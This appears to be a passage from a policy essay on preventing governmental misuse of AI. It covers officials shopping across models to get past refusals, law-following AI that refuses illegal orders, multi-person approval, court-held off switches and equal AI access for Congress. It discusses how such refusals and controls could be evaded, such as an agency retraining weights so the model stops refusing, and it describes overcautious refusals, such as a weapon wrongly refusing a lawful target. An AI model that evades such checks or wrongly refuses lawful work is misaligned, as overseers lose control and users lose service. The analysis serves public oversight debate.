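But an official who wants to misuse AI also benefits from having a choice. Suppose three companies' models each refuse a certain improper task 70% of the time, independently of each other. An official with one model has a 30% chance of getting the task done. If the official can try all three, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, because the attempt fails only if every model refuses. The figures are invented, but access to more models can only raise the chance.

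OpenAI, Google and xAI have all accepted contract terms that allow some version of "all lawful uses", and the Pentagon can move work to another supplier if OpenAI's few extra limits get in the way. Competition among suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon from their objections, which is roughly what Michael intended.

Requiring several models to approve each sensitive task could restrain the agency that uses them. With the same invented figures, in which each model approves an improper task 30% of the time, three models would all approve it about 3% of the time (0.3³) if their errors were independent. But the models might make the same mistakes if their developers had trained them on similar data. The requirement would also lead to more refusals of legitimate work. None of the agencies in these cases is known to require such a review.

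### How large the capability gap is

A group that hopes to outwit everyone else in the country needs a much better model than the others have. Amodei gives a sense of scale by comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The documented gaps are much shorter than three years: weeks of early access to Mythos and, by Epoch AI's estimate, a lead of about seven months over the trend in exploiting software flaws.

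The gap could grow. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so Amodei fears that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage". If progress speeds up, a lead of a few weeks would also be worth more. Developers may keep some abilities from the public indefinitely, as OpenAI planned to do with the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra. This evidence is about the future, but it is a good reason not to assume that head starts will stay as short as those of 2026.

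Comparing models also leaves out data and legal powers. A journalist may have nearly the same model as an intelligence agency, but does not have the agency's intercepted messages and cannot order anyone's arrest. For mass surveillance, an agency only needs a model good enough to read the data it already holds, and several public models probably are. The small gap between public and agency models is therefore a fairly strong argument against expecting a coup through superior strategy in the near future, but a poor argument against worrying about surveillance.

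### Training models to refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The agents would otherwise stay loyal to their users. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role.

The article argues for acting in advance because punishment afterwards may not work. If a prison warden deliberately withholds medicine from a prisoner and permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system did the same in the warden's place, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies to a "person" and the state itself may be immune. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about much else, but according to its report, few disputed that liability would deter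 a government's AI agents less than its human staff.

The proposal also addresses part of the Pentagon's complaint. *Law-Following AI* argues that laws passed by elected representatives are a more legitimate source of limits than the values of an AI company's employees. It cites Google's image generator, which in 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. A model that refused only illegal orders would permit every lawful use, which is all the Pentagon's clause requires.

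The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the law means. If a model accepts the opinion of the agency's lawyers, an official needs only a favourable opinion to get its cooperation. If it reaches its own view, the developer settles disputed legal questions through training, and much of the power returns to the company. The workshop's participants asked whether such a model should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, which judges disagree about.

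This objection is much less serious for flagrant crimes, because no respectable reading of American law lets a president murder an opponent. *Law-Following AI* concentrates on central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and its proposal would let agents take some legal risk in doubtful cases. But a model with such limits would not prevent the practices that worry Amodei precisely because they are legal, such as analysing everyone's public conversations. It may also lack the facts, such as whether a judge has approved a search.

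Mistakes in the other direction could be deadly. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop report that an autonomous weapon could leave soldiers undefended if it wrongly judged a lawful target to be illegal. This risk, a version of the one Michael fears, suggests starting with agents that do office work and surveillance, where a person can usually review a refusal before anyone gets hurt.

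It is also unclear whether developers can build such models reliably. The law offers some precedents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a parallel for an AI agent that has legal duties without being a legal person. The technical problem is harder, and *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will obey the law. An agency that holds the weights might also train the model to stop refusing, unless someone checks that the model in use is the one that passed the test.

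### Requiring several people to approve

Another remedy is to bar any official from starting a large task alone. Hastings-Woodhouse's board applies this idea to training and permissions, and an agency could apply it to individual operations. If three people must approve a task, and each would independently approve an improper one 20% of the time, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

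The main objection is that the approvers may not be independent. If one superior appoints all three for their loyalty, and each would therefore approve 90% of improper tasks, about 73% of those tasks would get all three approvals. The papers for Anthropic's exclusion carried several officials' names, but the reasoning in them came from Michael. At least one approver should therefore owe their job to a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or Congress.

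Approval also takes time and blocks some legitimate work. If each of the three approvers independently rejects 5% of legitimate tasks by mistake, about 14% of those tasks fail. That failure rate may be acceptable for a search through millions of Americans' messages, but it would be intolerable for a crew defending a ship against missiles.

In the later essay, Amodei suggests a version that avoids most of the delay, in which a legal panel or the courts would hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons. The military could act without asking first, and the panel could step in if it learned of an abuse. But the panel would have to learn of it in time, and an enemy might find a way to trigger the switch. The Pentagon would probably resist too, since it justified excluding Anthropic partly by the fear that an outsider could disable a model during an operation.

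### Giving Congress and the courts equal access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI projects to share their most capable systems with several parties, so that no single group has exclusive access. For the US government, that would mean giving Congress and the courts models as good as the executive's. A congressional committee has only a few staff to examine an agency with tens of thousands of employees. With a strong model, the staff could search a year of logs for suspicious patterns instead of reading a small sample.

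Amodei would extend the principle to citizens. Anyone facing a government lawsuit or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government may use against them. He compares this to the right to a lawyer. Access to such AI could matter a great deal in court, but it would not help people who never learn that an agency is watching them.

The obvious objection is that each additional copy of a model that can break into networks gives spies another one to steal, and members of Congress would be attractive targets. Running the model on a secure network for cleared staff would reduce this risk, which the executive also faces with its own copies.

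A more fundamental objection is that the committee's model, however capable, is of little use if an agency withholds the logs it would search. Equal access to AI would make a right to the records more valuable, but cannot replace that right. Access to the model also depends on who controls the subscription. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to Congress and the courts through the General Services Administration, an executive agency that suspended the company's models on its own AI service the day President Trump ordered it. Congress and the courts would need their own contracts to be sure of keeping a model that the president wanted them to lose.
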